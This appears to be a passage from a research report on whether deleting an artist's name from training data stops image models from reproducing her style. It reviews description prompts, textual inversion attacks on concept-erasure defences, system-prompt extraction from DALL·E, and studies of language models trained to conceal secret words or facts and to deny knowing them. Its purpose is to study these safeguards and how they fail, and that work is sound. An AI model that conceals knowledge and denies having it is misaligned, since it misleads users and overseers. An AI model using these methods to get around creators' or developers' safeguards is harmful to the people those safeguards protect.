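In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained another 52,000 models and used 100 or 1,000 labelled pictures, with 100 being between 0.01% and 0.5% of each dataset. These labels were enough to pick out the good models, and using them in training as well worked better still. The methods still worked when the researchers rounded the label values to five levels or gave each label a 10% chance of being random, and lost only some accuracy when the researchers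 labelled just two properties.

This only indirectly helps someone who has downloaded a finished model, because they can't choose from groups of 36 models or change the training, as the researchers could. Still, if 100 rough labels can identify a property that the pictures alone leave ambiguous, a small collection of Karsten's paintings might identify her style.

Sometimes a network develops a separate control for a property without any labels. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next byte of text, which is roughly the next letter. One of the 4,096 numbers, or units, in the model's internal state tracked whether a review was positive or negative. With a simple cut-off on that unit, the researchers classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly,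 compared with 92.88% when they used all 4,096.

The unit also controlled the sentiment of the reviews the model wrote. When the researchers fixed it at 1, the reviews were positive, and at −1 they were mostly negative, with the occasional kind sentence. The researchers had used labelled reviews to find the unit, but they didn't need many. On a standard test of sentiment in single sentences, a classifier using the model's units needed about a dozen labelled examples to match earlier systems and a few hundred to beat them all.

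Sentiment is a favourable case, however, because it affects the choice of words throughout almost every review. A model that ignores it keeps making worse predictions, whereas ignoring Karsten barely affects them. The model that learned sentiment had clear gaps on reviews of businesses such as restaurants, where extra labelled examples hardly improved its accuracy, perhaps because it had learned little about hospitality or atmosphere from product reviews.

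Evidence about individual writers is closer to Karsten's case. In *Beyond URLs*, the researchers fed their language models up to 100 tokens from each of 2,157 Guardian articles by 13 writers, then trained small classifiers to identify the author from the models' activations. Using activations from the later layers, the classifiers correctly identified the author of every article they hadn't seen in training. None of the label types in the study was an author's name. But the researchers call the task relatively straightforward, and the classifiers may have relied on each writer's usual subjects as much as on style. Recognising an author is also different from being able to write like one. Similarly, language models can store facts that they fail to give when asked.

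### Labels and the speed of learning

Studies of metadata (labels such as web addresses and topics) suggest that broad labels only help users select content, so removing them does not affect how well a model learns that content. This seems less true of fine-grained labels.

Gao and colleagues tested whether a label has to contain outside information to help. They had another language model read each document and write a two- or three-word topic for it, such as "technology leader biography". A model trained with these topics averaged 56.6 on ten tasks, compared with 56.7 for one trained with web addresses and 55.7 for one trained without labels. The topics came from the documents, so they contained nothing the model couldn't have worked out by reading on. Together with the earlier finding that random strings work as well as real addresses, this suggests that labels help mainly by showing which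 documents belong together. The researchers say they don't know exactly how this speeds up learning.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that only some labels speed up learning. Their model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when the test prompts included worked examples. Labels from a fixed list of 576 combinations of topic and format didn't speed up learning, but they did give users more control. Putting a suitable topic and format before the test questions raised that model's average score from 46.7 to 47.5. A label can therefore make a model easier to steer towards some content without helping it learn that content faster, which fits the view that removing a broad label mostly removes control.

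A painter's name is a much finer label, so removing it might slow learning as well. If the 60-to-100 ratio applied to individual painters, a model would learn about as much from Karsten's 600 unnamed paintings as from 360 named ones. This moderate loss would matter mostly for painters who barely have enough pictures. But nobody has tested the ratio on a single style, and the general effect is not fully settled either. Fan and colleagues tried to reproduce the method of Gao and colleagues, in which the last tenth of training has no addresses, and found no improvement on their own data and tests.

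Some of the benefit may not require real labels. *Beyond URLs* tested this by giving a model five blank tokens and letting it learn how to use them. The model's average score was 47.1, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training and 47.7 for training with web addresses. Its use of the tokens partly reflected the quality of the documents. The differences in score are small, but the results suggest that a model can form some useful groups of documents without labels.

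A model can also come to depend on labels. When Gao and colleagues put web addresses on every training document and then tested the model without them, its average score dropped to 50.3, more than five points below a model trained the ordinary way. Likewise, a model that had seen Karsten's paintings only with her name might be worse at producing her style without the name than a model that had never seen it.

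The difference between learning and control also explains why repeating or emphasising a deleted name doesn't help. Fan and colleagues steered their models with a version of the guidance used in image generation, which multiplies the unprompted probabilities by a ratio:

p(x|∅) · (p(x|c) / p(x|∅))^γ

Here ∅ means no label, and values of γ above 1 exaggerate the label's effect. In the Karsten example, a description raises her share from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. Applied to whole pictures, their setting of γ = 1.5 would raise it further, to between 1 in 4 and 1 in 5, leaving a little over 2 bits to find by trial and error. If a name doesn't affect the model's predictions, the ratio is 1 and stays at 1 however large γ is.

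## Reaching content by description and inferring the missing name

A user who can't call up Odile Karsten's style by name can still describe it. Famous cartoon and film characters show how well a description can replace a name, because image services try to stop users from generating them, often by blocking their names.

### Characters without their names

In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to generate 50 well-known characters, including Mario, Batman and Elsa, mostly with the open image model Playground v2.5. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, checked each picture for copyrighted characters. It agreed with the majority of six human judges on 82.5% of 200 sampled images.

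The researchers prompted the model with each character's name, with a description of about 60 words that omitted the name, and with lists of keywords. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and proposed the keywords. The researchers also repeated each test with the name as a negative prompt, which is text the system steers the picture away from. The table gives averages over repeated runs.

| Prompt | Characters produced, out of 50 | With the name as a negative prompt |
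|---|---|---|
| Name | 30.3 | 23.7 |
| 60-word description | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| 5 keywords common in captions with the name | 19.7 | 12.3 |
| 10 other keywords | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| 20 other keywords | 28.0 | 20.7 |
| 50 other keywords | 29.7 | 16.0 |

Fifty keywords worked about as well as the name. Sometimes two were enough, and "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario.

The two-word prompt is better evidence than the long description of what the model has stored. A control model that had never seen Mario might draw a recognisable copy from 60 words about his moustache, red cap and blue overalls, because the user has supplied the design. The prompt "videogame, plumber" doesn't include the cap or the overalls, so those details must come from the training pictures.

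Names were also sensitive to misspelling. When the researchers replaced one random letter in each name, the model produced only 8 of the 50 characters, and when they replaced three, it produced one. A description doesn't depend on any single word in this way, so a developer can't disable it by deleting one string from the captions.

### How much each word narrows the choice

In terms of the earlier bit calculation, each descriptive word narrows the mixture of things the model might draw. Let c be the prompt so far and s the character. Adding a word w multiplies the character's share of the output by p(w|s,c) / p(w|c), so the word supplies

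log2 ( p(w|s,c) / p(w|c) ) bits.

The ratio compares how often the word appears in captions for that character with how often it appears in all captions that fit the prompt so far. In an invented example, Mario is in 1 of every 100,000 training pictures, and "videogame" is in the captions of 1 picture in 200, including all of his. Adding "videogame" to the prompt raises his share of the matching pictures to 1 in 500, a gain of 7.6 bits. If "plumber" appears in a quarter of his captions but in only 1 of every 1,500 videogame captions overall, adding it raises his share to 3 in 4, a gain of another 8.6 bits. Two ordinary words can therefore identify a character almost as well as his name would.

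Keywords that overlap with words already in the prompt give less new information. Adding "overalls" to a prompt that contains "plumber" narrows the choice only a little further. This may be why going from 20 keywords to 50 added fewer than two characters, although the model may also have been unable to draw the remaining characters at all, since their names didn't work either.

The five keywords in the table came from counting how often each candidate word appeared alongside the character's name in LAION's captions. They worked nearly as well as the 60-word descriptions. This complicates label removal, because a developer who deletes "Mario" from those captions still leaves "plumber" in them.

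However, all the models in this study had learned from captions that included the names, and some descriptions may have worked because the models associated them with those names. He and colleagues generated 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by how close their embeddings were to that of the name. The closest descriptions produced about 25 characters and the most distant only 16. A description that the text encoder places near "Mario" may benefit from what the image network learned about that name. A model trained without the name would not have this benefit, so the figures in the table are probably too high for label-stripped models. It is unclear by how much, because the study did not test such a model.

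### Defences that depend on the name

One common defence is prompt rewriting, in which a language model turns the user's request into a description of a different character. He et al. imitated the version used with OpenAI's DALL·E, and the number of characters that could be generated by name fell from 30.3 to 14.3. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained more of the revealing keywords than those that didn't. Adding a negative prompt made up of the character's name and ten keywords lowered the count to 4.3, and the pictures still fitted the general request, such as "a cartoon mouse", at least as well as before. Rewriting and the negative prompt together reduced the count for SDXL from 33.0 to 1.7, but a video model still produced 11.3 characters.

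For a negative prompt to work on descriptions, the service has to identify the character the user is describing. That seems feasible, since a language model distinguished descriptions of copyrighted characters from ordinary prompts with 95% accuracy. The image model must also have learned to associate the name with the character well enough to steer away from it. A model trained without the label hasn't, so putting the name in a negative prompt has no effect. A developer who removes a label therefore gives up one way of blocking descriptions.

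Leaving the name out of the negative prompt may not weaken the defence much. When the researchers replaced it with "copyrighted character" and kept the ten keywords, the count rose only from 4.3 to 7.0. These defences also matter only on a hosted service, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them.

### Why a style is harder to describe

Characters are unusually easy to reach by description because they have fixed costumes and occupations that captions often mention. A painting's caption is more likely to give its subject and medium than its style. If Karsten's captions mention heavy outlines no more often than other painters' captions do, the ratio in the formula is 1, and her captions provide no bits of information linking the phrase to her, even if it describes her work well.

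The model can still combine what it learned from other pictures. It may have learned heavy outlines from comics and stained glass, and "green" and "sky" appear in many of its training captions. The result would have Karsten's most obvious traits, but a control model trained without her paintings could produce it too.

Much of a style also has no everyday name. People can recognise how a painter softens an edge or spaces the boats in a harbour without having a word for it, and whoever wrote the caption probably didn't have one either. Existing words, such as "expressionist", cover thousands of painters. A user can get close to Karsten's style with such words, but then has to sort through many pictures by eye.

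Under the DALL·E instructions that He and colleagues adapted, the language model must replace the name of any artist whose latest work dates from after 1912 with three adjectives for the style, an artistic movement or era, and the artist's main medium. Users got the system to reveal these instructions, so the wording may not be exact. OpenAI apparently expected the description to preserve some of the style without copying it. The study counted only characters, so it doesn't show how closely the images match the artist's style.

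Descriptions should work better on models trained with long generated captions, as DALL·E 3 was. Training captions that describe colours and outlines give users more words that work in prompts, even if the captions no longer name the painter.

### Requests that a model refuses

Language models often refuse a plain request but comply when a user rewords it. Rewording doesn't teach them anything new about the answer, so the ability must have survived the training that taught them to refuse.

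*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies an example that arose outside the laboratory. The Qwen3 language models have correct knowledge about some sensitive topics but were trained to conceal it. Several methods got the models to state the facts, and the best ones also worked on leading open-weight models. Some methods changed only the model's input text, while another fine-tuned the model. The input-only methods are stronger evidence that the models already had the knowledge, since fine-tuning can add knowledge as well as reveal it.

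A missing artist's name differs from a refusal that the right wording will get around, because a model has to recognise a name in order to refuse a request about it. The comparison with concept erasure has the same weakness. Password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a secret string, have likewise learned what the string unlocks. A label-stripped model has learned no connection between the name and the paintings, so the user has to describe the paintings rather than reword a request for "an Odile Karsten".

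### Working out that City 50337 is Paris

Sometimes a language model can supply the missing name itself. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) worried that a developer might delete a dangerous fact from the training data but leave enough clues for a model to reconstruct it. They tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on data that implied a fact without stating it.

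In one task, the researchers gave five large cities invented names such as "City 50337". Each training example stated the distance or compass direction between one of these cities and another place, usually a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances and rounded the results. A single distance places the unknown city somewhere on a large circle around the known one, so no single example could identify it, and the model had to combine many.

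After training on about 5,000 examples per city, GPT-3.5 named the city correctly 56% of the time when asked. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the questions contained none of the distances. They could also use the city's identity to answer other questions. When asked to pick a common food in the city from a list that included dishes from nearby countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

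When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, it did no better than the baseline. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had combined the clues during training, rather than recalling examples and working out the answer when asked.

The other four tasks hid a different kind of fact.

| Task | What the training data contained | Label in the data | Result |
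|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions between cities | "City 50337" | GPT-3.5 named the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of fair and biased coins | "KLS" | GPT-3.5 could often tell which way a coin was biased but not whether it was biased; GPT-4 could do both |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of simple rules | Six random letters | GPT-3.5 stated the rule about 65% of the time for x − 1, but showed no sign of knowing x + 5 |
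| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two rules | None | Models could pick out the two rules more often than the baseline, but still did poorly |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Five random letters | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, against 50% for guessing |

The results were inconsistent even within a task. For x + 5, the models often answered x + 2 or x + 3, as if they had learned that the rule added a small number but couldn't state which. Yet in another experiment they could define x + 883. In the coin task, all the models favored 0.8 when asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8. Those trained on 0.8 favored it more strongly, and the researchers could tell which bias 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had learned by comparing the strength of these preferences.

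Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in realistic, dangerous cases, which would require much more complex reasoning. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both, and current models are far stronger than either, so failure rates today are probably lower than those reported.

### An opaque label is still a label

The Paris result resembles label replacement more than label removal. "City 50337" contains no information about Paris, but it marks every example about the same city, just as "by zq81f" would mark all 600 of Karsten's paintings. The model also had a hint about what kind of thing the code referred to, because its instructions described the codes as a GPS company's labels for real cities.

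The mixture task removed this help. The researchers chose two of five simple rules and showed the model groups of three inputs and their outputs, using one of the two rules for each group. Neither the rules nor the pair had a name, and the instructions didn't mention that there were two. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. But when they listed all five rules and asked which ones could have produced the data, the model usually failed to pick exactly the right pair.

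This is the closest of the five tasks to Karsten's case. The model had clearly learned the content, since it could continue any group of examples correctly, but it was bad at identifying what it had learned. That fits the earlier argument that a network can learn a component of a mixture without a convenient way to select it. The training documents shared a few standard phrasings that could have served as a weak label, so content scattered through an ordinary dataset might be even harder to identify.

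Inference also favours famous answers. A system that reasoned perfectly would weigh each city by

p(city | distances) ∝ p(city) · p(distances | city)

where p(city) is how likely the city seemed before it saw any distances. With hundreds of distances, the second factor should overwhelm the first. But when the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 thought it was Istanbul, even when the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The two are about 350 kilometres apart. London and Paris are about equally far apart, and the models could tell them apart, so the distance can't have been the main problem. The researchers blame a strong preference for well-known cities, and chose five famous ones to avoid it.

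A model asked who painted an unlabelled Karsten might make the same mistake and name a better-known painter with a similar style. The 56% success rate therefore applies to cities that the model was already inclined to guess. The missing name is harder to recover when the content is obscure, and that is also when a developer is most likely to have removed it completely.

### Words that a model hints at but never writes

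In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, to play a game in which the model hints at a secret word but conceals the word itself. Another model wrote the training conversations, in which the assistant gave hints about a word such as "smile" and the user never guessed it. The word didn't appear anywhere in the fine-tuning data, so to give good hints in new conversations, the fine-tuned model had to infer it from the hints in the training conversations.

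Given only the hints, a different language model guessed the secret word at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the models. Asking a model directly for the word never worked, and prompts designed to trick it into revealing the word succeeded at least once for only 17.5%. The researchers also converted the network's intermediate activations into likely next words. For 75% of the models, the secret word was among the top five in at least one of ten attempts.

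Training likely gave these models a clear internal representation of the word, since every hint depended on it. In a later study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and several new collaborators found that the training data could also exaggerate the signal. In an earlier draft, they had fine-tuned models only on material related to the secret, which biased the activations towards it all the time. After they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, reading the activations largely stopped working when someone asked the model directly for its word. A model can refuse that question without representing the word internally. The signal was stronger while the model was giving hints.

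The later study also trained models on a fact about a person, the user's gender. The data consisted of 500 first-person questions on subjects such as health, with answers that suited one gender but never stated it. The trained models gave advice consistent with that gender and denied knowing it. A second model could identify the gender more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, using methods that relied only on text but needed more control over the conversation than a normal chat window allows. The models had learned the gender from answers that only implied it, although there were only two possibilities.

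Follow-up work has strengthened the evidence on secret words. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of each of four language models, one to conceal "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They read the activations of these twelve models with verbalizers, which are separate models trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. Each verbalizer was trained only on the original model, never on a version with a secret word.

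The researchers gave the models the same prompts, none of which contained any of the three words. The verbalizer produced the word that the model was hiding at 12% to 25% of positions in the text, and one of the other two words at no more than 2.8%. Because the text was identical, the difference must come from the fine-tuned weights. The models hiding the other words serve as controls, which makes this a much cleaner test than reading the activations of only one model.

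Other methods also recover the words. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) compared three ways of reading them from the activations of the 20 Gemma models. The average scores were 80%, 73% and 51%, counting closely related guesses, such as "music" for "song", as correct. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looked for groups of activations that appeared only after fine-tuning. In 17 of 21 models, at least one such group had the secret among its four closest words. Both studies used versions of the original guessing-game models, so the bias that the October 2025 study corrected may have made their task easier.

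### What happens if the name was never there

In all of these experiments, the model had already learned the answer's name. GPT-3.5 was trained on text about Paris long before it was fine-tuned on data about "City 50337", and Gemma had learned the word "smile" before it was trained to hint at it. Fine-tuning gave the model new evidence, which it could connect to a name from earlier training. This is closer to identifying something familiar from a description than to learning about something new.

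In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested what the earlier knowledge contributes. They invented three chatbots and fine-tuned GPT-4o on their names and descriptions, without examples of how they talk. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in which it had replied in one of these styles, and asked for its name.

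GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin from answers in German, but did badly on the other two chatbots. It was less likely to give the name Axolotl after seeing that chatbot's vowel-heavy answers than after seeing no examples. Control models that had never learned the names couldn't identify any of the chatbots. A model may therefore fail to connect a name with the behaviour even when the name is in its training data, and it can't make that connection if the name is missing. The models trained on the descriptions were better at saying how the chatbot behaved than at naming it, so a model may be able to recover a description even when it can't recover the name.

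A developer who deletes Odile Karsten's name from the image captions may still use a text encoder or a prompt-rewriting model trained on text about her. If the rewriting model has learned that she painted green skies with heavy outlines, then under a rule like DALL·E's it would replace "in the style of Odile Karsten" with roughly that description. The image model could use the description even though it never learned her name. A rule intended to keep users away from living artists' styles would then partly substitute for the deleted label. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove her name from the rewriting model's training data as well, or instruct that model not to describe her work.

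Even removing the name from the whole system would not prevent a user from getting the description elsewhere. He et al. had GPT-4 write their character descriptions and then gave them to other companies' image models, so the name and the pictures never had to be in the same model. A user could do the same with any chatbot trained on reviews of Karsten's exhibitions, or look at her paintings and write the prompt themselves. The image model doesn't have to infer her name if the user knows whose work it is and can describe it well enough.

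## Searching for a substitute label with textual inversion

Much of Odile Karsten's style has no word to describe it, but someone with a copy of the model doesn't need one. The image network receives words as vectors, and almost all possible vectors correspond to no word. One of these unused vectors may make the model produce her style, and textual inversion is a way to search for it.

### How the search works

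*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion so that people could put their own belongings, such as a toy or a mug, into generated pictures. It needs three to five example pictures. To capture a style, the user makes up a placeholder word and gives it a starting vector v, copied from a rough description such as "painting". The program adds noise to one of the examples and has the network predict that noise, given a stock caption, "A painting in the style of" followed by the placeholder. It then works out how a small change to each number in v would affect the error, and adjusts v to reduce the error. Gal and colleagues repeated this 5,000 times, which took about two hours on two graphics processors.

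The search minimises the same error as ordinary training:

v_new = arg min_v E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y, v))‖²

Here y is the stock caption and v is the vector in the placeholder's position. Ordinary training changes the network's weights θ, but textual inversion freezes them and changes only v. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, v has 768 numbers, so it fits in a file of about 3 kilobytes. Finding v requires the model's weights. Once someone has found it, anyone with the same model can load the file and use the placeholder in prompts like any other word.

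A learned vector can capture details that descriptions miss. Gal and colleagues asked people to describe objects in up to 12 or up to 30 words, well enough for an artist to recreate them. Pictures generated from these descriptions looked less like the objects than pictures generated from a single learned vector. Vectors far from those of real words captured more detail but combined less well with the rest of a prompt, such as a request for a new setting.

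A good vector raises the share of Karsten's style in the output mixture described earlier. The network's weights don't change, so the network must already have been able to paint her green skies and heavy outlines. This is why many researchers treat successful inversion as evidence that a model could already draw something, and why it is better evidence than success after fine-tuning.

### Recovering erased concepts

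Pham and colleagues used textual inversion to test concept erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and some example pictures but can't change the weights. The seven erasure methods work in different ways:

- Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the network to move away from a concept when a prompt names it.
- Unified Concept Editing (UCE) uses a formula to rewrite the cross-attention weights, so that the name leads somewhere else.
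- Forget-Me-Not trains the network to stop paying attention to the name.
- Ablating Concepts and Selective Amnesia train the network to draw something else in response to the name. For objects, the researchers chose kangaroos.
- Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion leave the weights alone and steer each picture away from the concept while the system generates it.

The researchers erased ten kinds of object, including churches, French horns and a fish called the tench. For each one, they learned a vector from 30 pictures in 1,000 steps, generated 500 images and counted how often an image classifier's top guess was the erased object. The original model averaged 77.9% when prompted with the objects' names. The last column below leaves out cassette players, which the original model drew recognisably only 6.4% of the time.

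| Method | Average, prompted by name | Average, learned vector | Lowest result with a learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 28.6% (golf ball) |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 18.6% (golf ball) |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.0% (church, English springer) |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% | 17.8% (chain saw) |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 2.0% (chain saw) |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% | 72.6% (tench) |
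| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0% | 79.5% | 72.0% (church) |

The last two methods have the highest recovery rates, but we learn the least from them about what erasure leaves behind, because the original weights are all still there and anyone who has them could turn the steering off. Ordinary textual inversion failed against both methods, and the researchers had to change the objective to make the vector counteract the steering.

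For the five methods that change the weights, results varied widely between objects, which the averages don't show. Forget-Me-Not kept churches and English springers at zero, but a learned vector brought parachutes back to 93.4%, close to the original 96.2%. A zero could mean that the model lost the object or that the search failed to find a suitable vector. Pham and colleagues also note that some models that resisted inversion produced poor images for unrelated prompts, so the erasure may have damaged them more generally.

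Sometimes the learned vector worked better in the erased model than the name had in the original. Garbage trucks went from 83.2% in the original to 89.6% after erasure with UCE. The erased model is unlikely to contain more information about garbage trucks than the original did. The vector may just specify them less ambiguously than the name does, or it may have picked up information from the example pictures.

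For artists' styles, the researchers used six example pictures per artist and asked 50 people to judge the results. Participants saw five real works and one other picture, and rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that the styles matched. Pictures that the erased models made from an artist's name averaged 1.31. Pictures made with a learned vector averaged 3.7, which was higher than the average for pictures the original model made from the artist's name.

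Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a much lower figure with a stricter test in *TINA+*. They ran the same kind of attack on an ESD model from which Van Gogh's style had been erased, and a classifier choosing among 129 styles identified his in only 8% of the images. An image can remind people of Van Gogh even if a classifier ranks another style higher, so whether a style counts as "recovered" depends heavily on who or what judges the images.

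Pham and colleagues also found that vectors learned on erased models could produce Van Gogh's style in the original model. They took this as further evidence that erasure had only moved the concept to different vectors. But a vector that described the style in detail would work in both models, even if the erased model no longer represented the style.

### Whether the vector carries the content itself

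Gal and colleagues designed textual inversion for things that a model probably hadn't seen, such as a user's own toy, and also used it to capture what they call an "unknown" style. A successful inversion could therefore mean that the model had learned Karsten's style, or that it had learned green skies and heavy outlines from other pictures and the vector encoded how to combine them.

The vector v has plenty of room for such instructions. By the earlier estimate, picking out Karsten's style among six million paintings takes about 13.3 bits. If each of v's 768 numbers has 16 bits, v has 12,288 bits, more than 900 times as many. The network may not be able to use them all, but v's size doesn't rule out the possibility that v carries part of the style itself.

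Experiments with language models show that a vector can carry content the model has never seen. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) searched for a vector that would make a frozen language model reproduce a particular text. With one vector, Llama-3.1-8B could predict at least 99% of the tokens in passages up to 1,568 tokens long, given the correct tokens before each one. This worked equally well for fan fiction published after the model's release. It also worked for up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, which the model can't have memorised. The comparison with textual inversion is loose, because each of these vectors reproduces one fixed text, whereas a textual inversion vector has to work for new pictures in new settings. But the results do refute the general claim that an input vector can only point to something the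 model already stores.

Pham and colleagues recognised the problem and ran two controls. In one, they tried textual inversion on four film characters. Their search of the training data had found many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099. In the other, they trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one without zeros, and tried to recover a zero from each. In both experiments, inversion worked much worse when the content was rare or absent in the training data.

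These controls are evidence against the idea that a vector can supply anything, but they only weakly support the percentages in the table. The paper shows both results as pictures, with no scores. The film characters differ in how hard their costumes are to draw, as well as in how often they appear in the data. The digit experiment has a proper control model, but its pictures are tiny and simple. Neither experiment shows how well inversion would have worked on a full-sized model that had never seen a French horn. ESD's 81.6% for French horns would be impressive if such a model scored 5%, but not if it could draw a convincing horn by combining features of trumpets and tubas 70% of the time.

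*Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a full-sized control, with a model trained only on photographs, about 9 million of them, after paintings and drawings were filtered out. The researchers then taught it painters' styles by light fine-tuning, which changes the weights, so their success doesn't show how much a vector alone could supply. The filtering also removed more than a control for Karsten would need to. A model trained without her work would still have been trained on millions of other paintings, and a vector could combine what it had learned from those.

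Controls of this kind are rare because they require so much computation. Ren and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 150,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, and even the photograph model took 11,432 hours. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) says that a model retrained without the concept should be the ground truth for erasure, but that the researchers lacked the resources to train one.

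### What can go wrong without a control

Searches over starting noise show that recovery can be misleading. An attacker can leave the prompt empty and look for starting noise that the model turns into a given picture. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that this search brought erased concepts back more than 92% of the time for every erasure method it tested. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) found that many different starting noises could lead an erased model to the same picture.

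Xiang and colleagues tried such a search on an untrained network with random weights. Classifiers still recognised its pictures as Van Gogh's style for 60% of the targets and as Taylor Swift for 88%. The noise has as many numbers as the compressed picture, so the search can encode the picture in the noise, and even an untrained network can pass it through.

The researchers then penalised starting noise that led to this shortcut. They could detect it because the overall size of the numbers fell far below what a diffusion process should produce. On the random network, recovery dropped to 0% for both targets, while on eight models with Van Gogh erased, it still ranged from 46% to 74%. This is much better evidence that erased models keep visual knowledge, but an untrained network is a weak control. A trained network that had never seen a Van Gogh might also reproduce one from carefully chosen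 noise, using what it had learned about brushstrokes and fields from other pictures. The search also reproduces a picture that the attacker already has, so textual inversion is more useful to someone who wants new pictures. Its vector can also store far less information about a specific picture.

### Gone or merely avoided

Newer erasure methods try to resist these attacks. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that make a model avoid a concept from methods that destroy the model's ability to draw it. The paper compares seven methods on ten objects and three styles, using 100 example pictures and 3,000 steps for each textual inversion.

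Some of the methods were designed to go deeper than those in the earlier study. RECE repeatedly finds vectors that bring the concept back and edits the model to block them. STEREO also searches for such inputs, then fine-tunes the model against them. Gradient ascent trains the network to become worse at denoising pictures of the concept. The task-vector method first fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept better, giving weights W_c, and then moves the original weights W the opposite way:

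W_erased = W − α(W_c − W)

The researchers set α to 1.75. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased objects. The last column shows its accuracy on pictures of other concepts, which the erasure was not supposed to affect.

| Method | Prompted by name | Learned vector | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x (changes cross-attention only) | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
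| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u (changes other layers) | 1.0% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The methods that kept recovery by inversion below 10% also did the most damage to other concepts. Gradient ascent may have destroyed the model's ability to draw a French horn, but partly by making it worse at drawing in general. Recovery rates also vary between studies. Pham and colleagues recovered 60.1% on average from ESD-u models, nearly twice the figure here, with fewer examples and steps. Nine of the ten objects were the same in both studies, so much of the gap probably comes from how each team carried out the erasure.

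Failed inversion doesn't prove that a concept is gone. The "extra noise" test adds random noise after each generation step, which can move the picture off the path the erased model would otherwise follow. It recovered more from the task-vector models than textual inversion did, and sometimes produced a church where inversion had failed. The test uses no example pictures, so the church can't have come from a learned vector. Part of the improvement may come from selection, though, because the researchers made 24 versions of each picture and kept the one that best matched the concept.

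Lu and colleagues also had the original model run the first few of 50 generation steps and the erased model run the rest. With models erased by STEREO, the concept appeared in 3.2% of pictures when the original model ran five steps and 21.2% when it ran ten. The content the original model supplied can't alone explain the 21.2%, because models erased by gradient ascent produced the concept only 3.2% of the time after the same ten-step start.

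A concept can also have several substitute labels. *SuMa* (2025) describes repeatedly using textual inversion to find a vector for a concept and then removing it. The vectors found in the first four rounds still held substantial information about the concept. By the fifth, little seemed to be left of some concepts, including Van Gogh's style. Blocking every combination of the first three vectors was enough to disable the later ones. This suggests that a defender has to block a small region of vectors, which is harder than deleting one name but may be feasible. *VisualErase* (2026) argues that defences built around prompts and vectors are still too narrow, and tries to redirect how the model forms the picture.

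Recent evidence on styles is mixed. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) recorded how the original model's activations changed when a prompt named a concept, then added a few dozen of the relevant features back into erased models. Cats reappeared in 62% to 81% of pictures for five of six erasure methods. Van Gogh's style returned in at most 15% of pictures and Monet's in none, but Seurat's returned in 55% to 94%. Seurat's style may be easier to restore because his small dots create a distinctive texture. Adding random features usually did little, so the effect was specific to the concept. But the researchers acknowledge that the added features, which came from the original model, may have supplied some of what the erased models lacked.

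### A concept that never had a name

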